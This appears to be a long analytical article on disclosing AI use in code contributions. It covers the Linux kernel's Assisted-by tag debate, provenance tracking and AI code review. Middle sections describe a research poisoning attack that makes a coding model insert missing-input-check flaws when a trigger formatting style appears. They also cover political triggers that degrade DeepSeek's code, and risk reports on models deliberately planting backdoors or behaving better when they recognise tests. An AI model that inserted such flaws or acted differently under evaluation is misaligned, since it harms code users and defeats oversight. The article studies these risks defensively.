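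Hildenbrand, another memory-management maintainer, agreed that enforcement was impossible but was less worried about it. He found it easy to spot people who used AI irresponsibly, and he didn't mind if people who knew what they were doing used it. Maintainers' judgement may well be enough to catch careless submissions in bulk, but it would not have helped with Levin's hash-table patch, which was a tidy change from an experienced developer.

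### How much did the AI do?

Hildenbrand wanted to know how far a contributor had relied on the LLM. He proposed adding a comment to the tag, with examples that ran from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". A reviewer could ignore the first and would want to know about the last before opening the patch. Ryabitsev tried a more compact form:

`Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`

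He had found it fairly easy to teach a coding agent to fill in the brackets. By 3 July, Pinchart thought most people in the discussion saw how someone had used AI as the most important information, and he offered to support a patch that replaced the model's name with a note such as "generate some test cases".

These notes would tell reviewers more than a plain yes-or-no tag. If most tagged patches involved a model only to translate the description, reviewers will learn to ignore the plain tag. But the notes depend on honesty even more than the tag does, and few people would admit to the last of Hildenbrand's examples. If an agent fills in the note, it also can't include what the user rewrote afterwards. Stoakes liked the idea but expected the answers to be vague.

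Brauner did not want to chase contributors for such details. He thought each part of the kernel could set its own rules, and the memory-management developers could make theirs as elaborate as they liked. Hildenbrand doubted that each part of the kernel should have its own tags. He wanted either one very simple rule for everyone or no rule at all, and would also have been happy with a note in the cover letter. None of the proposals for describing how the AI was used became part of the kernel-wide tag.

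### Dropping the model's name

The developers agreed much more easily on dropping the model's name. Pinchart strongly objected to free advertising, and Kroah-Hartman didn't care what the tag said. He mentioned companies that refuse to let their developers show the model's name, and Theodore Ts'o, another long-standing maintainer, pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public.

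On 22 July, Corbet (2026) reposted Brauner's change in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his job to set such policy, so he asked for the opinion of the Technical Advisory Board, the group of kernel developers that the original document had come from. He also asked the maintainer who was stripping the tags whether the change would be enough to make them stop. Stoakes, Layton, Koolstra, Hildenbrand and Mauro Carvalho Chehab approved the patch.

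That same day, Layton noticed that checkpatch flagged the new form of the tag, which names neither an agent nor a model. Developers had only recently updated checkpatch to accept the tag.

By early September the documented form was `Assisted-by: LLM`. Hora and colleagues also recorded the change in their survey of AI policies.

### Back to the cover letter

The simpler tag lasted only a few months before kernel developers agreed, in October 2026, to remove the requirement altogether. According to LWN's account, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", but agreed that the information doesn't need to be in the changelog and suggested putting it in the cover letter.

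Many reports left out the second half. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported that people no longer had to declare their use of LLMs. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) more precisely described the change as the end of a tag. On 16 October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still presented it as a proposal. According to *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA* (2026), on the French site Developpez, Torvalds, who called a ban on AI "utterly stupid", also argued with a developer who wanted contributors to keep disclosing their use of AI.

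The documentation changed soon afterwards. In August, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still instructed an AI assistant that had fixed a bug to add an "Assisted-by" tag and no sign-off. By early November, that instruction only banned the sign-off, and the documentation no longer had a section on attribution. The human submitter still had to review the code and take responsibility for it. The page also still refers to separate guidelines for AI-generated content. Pinchart had pointed out in July that those guidelines called for disclosure independently of the tag, so removing the tag did not remove every request to disclose.

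Layton had suggested this arrangement in July. He thought a note in the cover letter would give everyone what they wanted, because contributors could describe their LLM use in as much detail as they liked. For a single patch without a cover letter, they could put the note in the space for comments that Git leaves out of the history. Reviewers such as Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart still get their signal if contributors provide it, and Brauner gets a history without advertisements. Stoakes loses the fixed wording, which he preferred because it is easy to notice and search for.

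People who want to find AI-written code later have lost the most. The emails stay in the public archive, but a developer would have to trace each commit back to its email and then interpret what its author wrote. LPAR complains that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will easily be able to tell whether LLM-written code is the cause. That is true, but it was nearly as hard to tell before, because about 5% of commits had tags and many contributors ignored the rule.

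The same post argues that the kernel could lose its copyright protection in the United States, and with it the power to enforce its licence, because the Copyright Office expects applicants to claim only the parts that people wrote. The old tag would have done little to prevent this, because it did not identify which lines a person had written.

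## Does provenance help find subtle flaws that a model puts into code?

Provenance is most useful after someone has learned that a particular model writes faulty code. A record of model versions can then cut the search for that model's work from thousands of commits to hundreds. The kernel project gave up this ability in 2026, when it dropped first the model's name from its tag and then the tag itself. Before a merge, knowing that AI wrote a change helps a reviewer much less.

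The value of the record also depends on where a flaw came from. A model can make an ordinary mistake, reproduce a flaw because an attacker tampered with its training data (known as poisoning), or deliberately insert one to pursue its own aims. A reviewer who notices a missing permission check usually can't tell which of these happened. Ordinary mistakes are common and well documented. The evidence on poisoning comes from laboratories, and the evidence on deliberate flaws is mainly AI companies' assessments of their own models.

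### Ordinary mistakes

Published rates of insecure AI code vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the code around each one, and asked six coding agents to write it again from a specification that described what the software should do but didn't mention security. There were three tasks for each vulnerability, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a larger part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original vulnerability still succeeded.

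GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working code for 89.1% of the tasks, but only 24.7% of its solutions both worked and withstood the attack. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, scored 25.1%. But these were hard cases, because someone had already made a security mistake at each of these places, and the researchers favoured large projects and complicated fixes for most of the set. Veracode, which sells security testing, reports a higher average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), with no improvement over four years.

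Everyday commits look much safer. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub projects for commits whose author, email address or trailer identified an AI tool, and ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit. Of 302,579 such commits, 5,142 (1.7%) introduced at least one security issue. In a Microsoft project, for example, Copilot put a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, and the flaw remained for several weeks.

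The true rate could be lower than 1.7%, because the checkers flag some risky patterns that nobody could exploit. It could also be higher, because they are poor at detecting a missing permission check when they have no information about who should have access. The AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of all the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked, most of them minor, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

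Some of these mistakes start in older code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took real C and C++ projects, removed code at 20 places where programmers had once made a memory error, and asked agents to fill the gaps. They prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere mostly contained the necessary safety check and one where it mostly didn't.

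All five agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure version, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%. When asked to explain their insecure solutions, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The effect was only 3.4 points when agents wrote a new web application beside insecure ones they didn't need to read.

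When a model copies a flaw from existing code, the provenance record correctly lists the model as the author of the copy, but a person may have written the original. A developer who checked only the model's commits would fix the copy and miss the original, which another agent could then copy.

### Poisoned models

An attacker can also train a model to write insecure code. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who trains an open-weight model to insert a chosen type of flaw when the surrounding code follows a particular formatting style, then publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The attacker doesn't need to change the victim's instructions, because the victim's own formatter produces the style that triggers the flaw.

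In the most successful test, the poisoned model wrote code without proper input checks in 95% of the cases where the code had the trigger style. On standard programming tests, it did only slightly worse than before. A company that tried out the model on code in another style would see little wrong with it, while a project that used the trigger style would repeatedly receive insecure functions. Of the popular Python repositories whose rules the researchers examined, 68% require a code style.

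The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried it out. The attacker must persuade developers to install the model, and the researchers used open models that are now well behind the best ones. Some attacks need no trigger, because the model learns from planted examples to write the flaw whenever someone asks for a certain kind of function. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found that widely used detection methods have significant limitations against such attacks.

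A record of exactly which model wrote each piece of code would be very useful for finding flaws inserted by a poisoned model. A reviewer who sees a single unchecked input has no reason to suspect more than a mistake, but one who can list everything the model wrote may notice the same mistake in 30 places.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model's code can also become less secure for reasons its developer never intended. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks and added 121 combinations of irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. It sent every prompt five times and had another LLM judge the code. Without the extra details, 19% of the answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code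 was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

The 27.2% figure represents 68 of 250 answers, so chance could easily move it five points either way. It is also one of 121 combinations, and the most striking of many results usually overstates the effect. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked particularly bad cases, because CrowdStrike gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code.

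CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line gave these words negative associations, which affected the code the model wrote. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of side effect, in which training a model for one narrow purpose makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

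In this case, a record of the model's version would not be enough to separate the affected code from the rest. Developers would also need the prompts, which Spinellis's proposed headers and Git AI's session links can preserve. But CrowdStrike put the trigger in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), which a saved conversation may not include.

### A model with aims of its own

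AI companies also consider whether a model might plant flaws because it has goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, listed backdoors left in code to help future misaligned models as one possible route to catastrophe. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again named inserting vulnerabilities as a threat and judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

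METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and broadly agreed, but was less confident in the tests behind it because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. But in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists.

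These ratings are a company's judgements of the risk that its own products will cause very serious harm. They show that a leading developer takes the possibility of sabotage seriously and can't rule it out by testing. They don't measure how often a model sabotages code, so they aren't comparable with the 1.7% of commits that introduced security issues.

If investigators found that a model had planted a flaw, any others it had planted might look nothing like the first. Searching for similar code would then be of little use, and developers would need a list of all the code the model had written.

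### Look harder, but where?

A bare AI label gives the reviewer a reason to check the whole change more carefully, but it doesn't identify a line to start from or a kind of mistake to look for. Most of the extra checking will find nothing. If 1.7% of AI commits introduce a security issue, a reviewer who studies 100 labelled commits will see about two that do. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests that projects accepted or rejected without discussion, found that 98.53% of them left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged.

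It isn't clear that the label marks riskier code either. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared likely AI-written code with matched human code and found that commits involving AI were smaller but needed more changes afterwards. But Khosravani and Mockus found that AI commits preceded human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. They think this is because developers give agents a lot of maintenance work. Their data also lacked many later commits, so they could not always tell which commit came just before a fix.

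A label is more useful to a reviewer who knows what AI code tends to lack. In tests by Wu and colleagues, six agents produced working, secure code in 34.3% of tasks involving memory errors, but in 0.7% of those that required withholding sensitive information. Careful programmers check the bounds of an array without being asked, but which customer records an employee may see is a policy that the specification didn't state. A reviewer who knows about this weakness might look at a change that adds Ana's late-fee function to a website and ask whether one customer can see another's fees. Reviewers who don't know about it won't learn it from the label.

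### Finding affected code later

Suppose a project has 10,000 commits. AI helped with 6,000 of them, and 400 of those used a model version that later turns out to write faulty permission checks. If checking a commit takes 15 minutes, the search depends on the records as follows:

| Records | Commits to check | Affected commits among them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version on every AI commit | 400 | 400 | 100 hours |
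| "LLM" on every AI commit | 6,000 | 400 | 1,500 hours |
| No tags | 10,000 | 400 | 2,500 hours |
| Model version, but only 60% of AI users disclose | 240 | 240 | 60 hours |

The generic tag rules out only the 4,000 human commits. The version number also rules out the 5,600 commits made with other models, and saves 1,400 hours.

Incomplete disclosure removes much of this benefit. In the last row, developers quickly find 240 of the affected commits, but the other 160 are among 6,400 untagged ones, of which 4,000 are human and 2,400 are undisclosed AI work. To be sure of finding all 400, developers would have to check 6,640 commits, more than they would with a complete set of generic tags.

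Whether detailed or complete tags are more useful therefore depends on how thorough the search has to be. A team with only 100 hours can check 400 commits. If 60% of AI users add version tags, the team would check the 240 tagged commits and 160 untagged ones, and about 244 of those 400 would be affected. If every AI commit has a generic tag, the team would have to pick 400 of the 6,000 at random, and only about 27 would be affected. Version tags are better for a small team even when they are incomplete, while complete generic tags are better for a bank that must account for every affected commit.

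A disclosure rate of 60% is also optimistic, because few of the developers surveyed by Kashif and colleagues always declared AI-generated code. If the people who disclose also check their code more carefully, the undisclosed commits will contain more than their share of the flaws.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* already runs a search of this kind in the opposite direction, starting from published vulnerabilities and looking for AI's part in them. It takes the commit that fixed a vulnerability, uses blame to find the commit that introduced it, and checks that commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as trailers and agents' email addresses. An LLM then judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

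By 24 March 2026, Vibe Security Radar had checked 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. That total is a minimum, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the researchers could trace, and the tracker can't detect AI tools that leave no sign in the commit. The researchers estimate that the true number is five to ten times as high, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, had more than 300 advisories, but the researchers could confirm AI's role in only about 20 because most traces of AI had been removed from its history.

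Missing tags also distort comparisons between tools. A tool that signs every commit will appear in such a tracker more often than an equally safe one that signs none. Copilot, for example, rarely leaves a trace in commits, so its absence from a list of faulty commits is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Why the version matters

Models differ enough that knowing which version wrote the code is informative. Wu and colleagues tested six agents on 450 tasks. All six produced working, secure code for 19 tasks, none did for 252, and results varied between agents for the other 179 (40%). Some of that variation is luck, since each agent tried each task only once.

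The agents also failed in different ways. Security experts examined 20 failures from each and found that Kimi-K3 tended to leave out any protection the specification didn't mention, while GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote security checks that the program never ran. A developer who knew which agent wrote a piece of code would know better what to look for, at least until a new version failed differently.

Developers can also use version records to discover that a model is faulty. In the invented project, suppose that 5% of the 400 commits from the faulty version contain a security flaw, against 2% of the other 5,600 AI commits. That makes 20 flaws where developers would expect eight, which should attract attention. If every commit is labeled only "LLM", developers see 132 flaws in 6,000 commits, an overall rate of 2.2%, and have no reason to suspect any one version.

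Liu and colleagues had this problem when they studied real commits. They counted all versions of Claude as one tool, and did the same for the other assistants. They found that 11.5% of Claude's commits and 7.5% of Copilot's introduced at least one issue of some kind, but their data don't show whether newer versions were better than older ones.

Such a search requires an exact model name. A company may update a model without changing the short name developers use for it. Someone who installs a poisoned copy of an open-weight model may record it under the original's name. Signing the record wouldn't correct that error, so a hash of the model file would be safer. A project that objects to advertising in commit messages, as the kernel's developers did, could keep exact versions in a separate file.

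Developers can find some flaws without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the code. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K3 wrote code that read uploaded files with a standard function that lets an attacker's file create unwanted objects inside the program. A developer can search an entire project for calls to that function in seconds, and the search will also find the calls people wrote. The version record is more useful when the flaw is a missing piece of code, such as a permission check, because there is no text to search for.

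Even a perfect list of 400 commits may not include all the flawed code, because agents imitate insecure code that they find in a project, as Sun and colleagues showed. If a faulty version wrote a bad permission check in January, a different model may have copied it in June. The copy is correctly recorded as the second model's work, so it isn't on the list. Developers therefore have to look for similar code as well as for other work by the faulty version.

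### The backdoor from a trusted account

The attack on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, shows the danger of focusing scrutiny on AI code. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund investigated why OpenSSH logins had become about half a second slower, and found a backdoor. It came from "Jia Tan", an account that had made useful contributions for more than two years and had become one of the project's maintainers.

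An AI label would not have helped, because the changes came from an established human account. Reviewers who saved their closest attention for AI-labelled code would have looked at them less closely. An attacker who did use a model would have no reason to disclose it. More careful reading of the repository could not have uncovered the whole attack either, because the attacker had hidden the malicious program in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged releases.

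Provenance did help after Freund's discovery, because developers could search for everything else submitted under the same account name, including to other projects. The maintainers of libarchive, a library for reading archive files, reversed a 2021 change in which the account had removed a safeguard from the code that prints error messages. Searching by that name could not find anything the attacker had submitted under a different name.

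## What would help a reviewer more than an AI label?

A developer tracing a faulty model's code after a release needs a complete record, but a reviewer with a queue of unmerged changes mostly needs time. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, write that review, not code generation, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. An AI label can only help reviewers move time from some changes to others, and it helps less as more changes carry the label.

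Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes for ten changes and spends four times as long on each labelled change as on each unlabelled one:

| Labelled changes | Minutes for each labelled change | Minutes for each unlabelled change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | – | 10 |
| 2 of 10 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 5 of 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 of 10 | 10.8 | 2.7 |

If nine of the ten changes are labelled, each labelled change gets at most 11.1 minutes, even if the reviewer skips the tenth. That is barely more than it would get without any labels.

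*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traceable AI use in 17% of the latest pull requests it studied from open-source AI research projects. At that rate a label could still direct reviewers' attention, but the figure excludes AI use that left no trace. AI code may already be more common in parts of the Linux kernel. In November, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reported many such fixes in a test version of Linux 7.4. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, BPF, the part that runs small programs inside the kernel, had more AI-written fixes than bug reports. If everyone there disclosed AI use, most fixes might carry a label, which would help later searches but make the label less useful for deciding what to review closely.

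### What reviewers ask for

Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they review human-written and AI-authored pull requests, and reported the answers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* and a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

Of the respondents, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-authored changes. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 19.4% said they would block the change if a human wrote it, and 43.9% if an AI did. But they didn't report using more kinds of checks on AI-authored changes. When a change contained difficult logic, they reported using about three kinds on average, whether a human or an AI had written it.

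People described these habits, but nobody observed their reviews. The question about AI code also always came after the same question about human code, on the same page, which may have encouraged contrasting answers.

The survey is more useful for what reviewers want contributors to supply. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to choose the two most useful items from a list, although the form let them choose more:

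| Supplied with the change | Chosen for human-written changes | Chosen for AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| A minimal reproduction or test-first evidence | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| A summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| A person's statement that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
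| Smaller, staged pull requests | 40.2% | 33.5% |
| Benchmarks or measurements | 18.8% | 21.8% |
| A named maintenance owner | 13.8% | 12.6% |

Even for AI-authored changes, more respondents wanted to know what the change was for than which parts the AI wrote. The summary that 35.6% chose is also much more informative than a label, because it would show Ben which of Ana's 40 lines she had worked on.

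### Who does the missing work?

If the contributor doesn't explain the purpose of a change or test it, the reviewer has to work out the purpose and run the tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls this "reviewability debt". One respondent to its survey objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one kernel reviewer stepped back because AI slop wasted too much time.

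Respondents mostly objected to unfinished work. They were most likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request if it had a vague, generic AI-written description (64.9%), was very large and not clearly divided (51.0%), or changed behaviour without tests (51.0%). Only 13.4% said they now review AI-authored changes last. If a newcomer's pull request looked like a careless AI submission, 55.6% would first ask the contributor to show that they understood it, and 12.6% would close it if it seemed to be unmodified AI output.

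A project's disclosure form can therefore ask what the change should do and how the contributor checked it. This moves some of the work of explaining and checking the change back to the contributor, while a form with only an "AI used" box leaves all of it to the reviewer. Contributors can still paste in a model's answers, so the reviewer also needs something they can check.

### A person who can answer questions

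The survey suggests that a name alone doesn't help a reviewer much. For AI-authored changes, 33.9% of respondents wanted a statement that a person could explain and maintain the code, but only 12.6% chose a named maintenance owner. Most projects already have a name on every commit.

A better test is to ask the contributor a question. When judging a newcomer's AI-authored pull request, 82.4% of respondents gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first feedback, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. If Ben asks Ana what happens when a customer pays half the bill on time, he can judge from her answer whether she has thought about part payments. A chatbot could write that answer for her, but she would find it harder to fake a conversation or a call.

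Questions help only with things the reviewer has noticed or thinks to ask about. Levin could have answered almost anything about his patch except why it deleted a marking, because he had missed that too. A general question such as "does this change anything that the description leaves out?" might have made him look again. It takes seconds to ask and is just as useful for human-written code.

### Tests that a person has checked

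Respondents used tests more often when reviewing AI-written changes, but were less often convinced by them. For difficult logic, 65.0% said they run or inspect tests when AI wrote the change, compared with 52.1% when a person did. But 23.8% named tests of the risky behaviour as what most often convinces them to approve an AI-written change, compared with 41.0% for a human-written one. More than half relied instead on their own reasoning about the critical cases.

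That caution makes sense if the same model wrote the code and the tests. Suppose a company charges late fees only when a payment is *more than* 30 days late, but Ana's agent writes code that charges them from day 30. It then writes a test that expects a fee on day 30. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code, so it doesn't show that the code follows the company's rule.

Ana can find the mistake without reading the function by comparing the expected results for days 29, 30 and 31 with the company's rule. If she writes "I checked these three against the contract", Ben can repeat the check in a minute. For a bug fix, she can also show that the test failed before the change and passes after it, which rules out tests that would pass no matter what the code does.

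Tests say little about behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as the small loss of speed that Levin's deletion could have caused.

### Prompts and session logs

A reviewer can sometimes spot a misunderstanding by reading the prompt. If Ana asked for a fee "after 30 days", Ben can see that the instruction was ambiguous and check that boundary first. Reading the full session is a much less efficient use of his time. If he has ten minutes for the change and spends six of them on the transcript, he has four left for the code. Much of the transcript will be the model's own explanations, which may be wrong. One respondent said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

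A short statement of what Ana wanted, with a link to the log, would give Ben most of the benefit. Kernel developers proposed adding notes to their tag about how the contributor used AI, and such notes are similarly quick to read. The complete log is more useful to someone who later investigates why a model made a particular mistake.

### Smaller and simpler changes

When deciding how far to trust a change, 57.7% of respondents considered its size if AI had written it, against 45.0% if a human had. Size can't be the whole problem, since Levin's patch was tiny. If the removal had been a separate patch, as Rostedt wanted, anyone who read its description would have learned about the deletion. So it helps to give each change a single purpose as well as to keep it short. But the author has to notice an unrelated edit before they can separate it, and they are most likely to miss one in code they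 didn't write.

Splitting changes also adds to the queue, and reviewers seem to struggle with volume. In the projects that *Comprehension Audits* examined, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it. For accounts that submitted pull requests in bulk through automation, the rate was below 30%. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted to limit how many AI-authored pull requests a contributor can have open at once. These figures support applying such a limit to all pull requests, whether or not AI wrote them.

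A project could also warn reviewers when code is complex. Software can estimate complexity, for example by counting the branches in a function, so the warning wouldn't depend on anyone's honesty. Singh and colleagues varied the code itself and didn't test such a warning, so their finding on complexity is better evidence for simplifying code than for adding a warning.

### Sorting by risk

Respondents' answers depended far more on the kind of change than on who wrote it. The companion paper reports how many would be likely to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For a low-risk clean-up, 86.2% said this was likely if a person had written it and 73.6% if AI had. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. AI authorship lowered acceptance by about 13 percentage points for the clean-up and 3 for the security-sensitive code,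 while the difference between the two kinds of change was about 78 points for human-written code.

Authorship mattered most for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). If the contributor claimed that behaviour was unchanged, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a person's change, but only 19.7% would probably accept an AI's. Levin's hash-table patch was close to this kind of change. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of authorship, because the AI version of the question referred specifically to further *human* explanation.

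Risk has two practical advantages over an AI label for deciding which changes need the most attention. Software can detect which files a change touches, so contributors don't have to declare anything. The project can also decide how many changes count as risky. If it marks the two riskiest of every ten, reviewers can spend 25 minutes on each, whether AI wrote one of the ten or all of them. Reviewers can then ask for evidence that suits the risk. Respondents' suggestions included a plan for undoing database changes and a specialist's approval for changes to access permissions.

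The main danger of relying on the list is that attacks and accidents can also come from code ranked as low-risk. The xz attacker hid malicious code in files that looked like test data, which most projects would rank near the bottom. A harmless-looking helper function can also become dangerous when payment code starts to use it. Changes ranked as low-risk therefore still need some review, and it helps to pick a few at random and review them fully.

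### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every change, however long the queue. Whether that improves review depends on what people do with its comments.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers did 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. They reviewed some programs unaided, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last type of review themselves but presented it as automatic.

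The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, and they mostly looked at the places it pointed to. They reported a larger number of minor problems than when they worked alone, but not of serious ones. Even the perfect list didn't save them time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Today's models are much better at finding bugs, so the result for serious problems may be out of date, but the tendency to look where the AI points could last longer.

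Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced an AI reviewer that reads every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list and several others. He tested it on 1,000 recent bugs, which he identified through "Fixes" trailers, and Sashiko found 53% of them. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, since each bug had already entered the kernel.

That is good evidence that an AI reviewer can add to human review. It doesn't show that the AI is the better reviewer, because the test left out every bug that people had caught before merging. It also doesn't show how many false alarms Sashiko raises, because a program that flagged every line as a bug would have scored 100%.

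Maintainers disagree sharply about Sashiko's false alarms. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of memory-management review and cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that this figure counted whole reviews, not individual comments. In the May mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements* (2026), Krzysztof Kozlowski put false positives at roughly 80–90%, while another developer trusted Sashiko significantly more than human reviewers.

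Morton and Kozlowski could both be right. Suppose each review makes five comments, and each comment has a 17% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

so about 60% of reviews find something real, although 83% of the comments are wrong. If it takes ten minutes to disprove a comment, the four or so false ones in each review cost about 40 minutes. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, a conference talk by a Google engineer, argues that a confident report about an invented hardware detail costs more than a missed bug, because a maintainer has to spend time disproving it.

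Developers are trying to filter out such comments. Posch reports that Kicinski runs several leading models on each patch to do this. *Learning From Developers* (2026), based on ten years of memory-management reviews, presents a rule-based checker that uses LLMs and has a false-positive rate 1.6 times lower. In the example above, a reduction of that size would still leave about half of the comments wrong.

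### A comment that comes with proof

Maintainers respond much better when an AI reviewer demonstrates the bug. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, note that only 21.2% of Sashiko's review emails get a reply, and that an earlier check of 48 discussions found 16 incorrect reviews. They built a system that takes a written report and tries to produce a program that triggers the bug. It works in two stages:

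1. It reproduces old kernel bugs and records, for each part of the kernel, which steps worked and how it got past the failures.
2. For a new report, it follows those steps. One agent writes the program while another prepares a suitable kernel, and both make corrections until the bug appears or they give up.

In one of their examples, a patch added support for a family of algorithms that don't need a key, so it left out the function for setting one. Older code elsewhere called that function without checking that it existed, which could crash the kernel. A reviewer who read only the patch would have seen nothing wrong.

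The system produced working programs that trigger the reported bug for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reports. When the researchers sent these to the mailing lists, maintainers confirmed 34 of them (69.4%), compared with 9.3% for Sashiko's written reports alone. Selection explains part of the increase, because a bug that a program can trigger is more likely to be real. But even as a share of all 100 reports, maintainers confirmed at least 34%, more than three times the usual rate.

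A contributor can also include a program or test that shows what a change does. This gives the reviewer something to check, whether a person or a model wrote the change. It doesn't help the reviewer judge design or readability, or find a bug that is hard to trigger.

### A second check or a substitute?

Suppose Ben finds 40% of the defects in a change when he reads it himself, and an AI reviewer finds 50%. If their misses are independent, together they find 70%, because the AI catches half of the 60% that Ben misses. If Ben checks only the places the AI flags, the total falls to 50%. This is still better than Ben's 40%, so the team may see an improvement and not realise that it has lost most of the benefit of his reading.

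Ben could keep the benefit by reading the change before he opens the AI's comments. The 2024 experiment didn't test this order, because developers in the two assisted groups had the AI's review from the start. It would also help if the AI reviewer didn't make the same mistakes as the code's author. If the same model wrote and reviewed Ana's function, it may misread the 30-day rule both times. A different model is a safer choice, though different models can still make the same mistakes.

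Repository records don't show whether people read less when an AI reviewer is present. Duma and colleagues found that AI tools dominated the reviews of agents' pull requests and that human-written ones were more likely to get only human reviews, but this doesn't show that AI comments replaced human reading. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites research on agents' pull requests in which developers adopted far fewer suggestions from AI reviewers than from people. In the same research, agents could speed up decisions without reliably improving the reviews.

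An AI reviewer may help most where no human is reviewing the code. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that 55.29% of kernel patches received no response over the past year. The submitter of such a patch could at least fix the real bugs an AI finds before asking a maintainer to review it.

The project still has to record which reviews came from an AI. In the May thread, Kozlowski promised to reject every tag that AI review tools produced, and the other developer replied that they would ignore the objection unless there was an official policy. If a project counts those tags as reviews, its history can show that a patch passed review when no person had read it.
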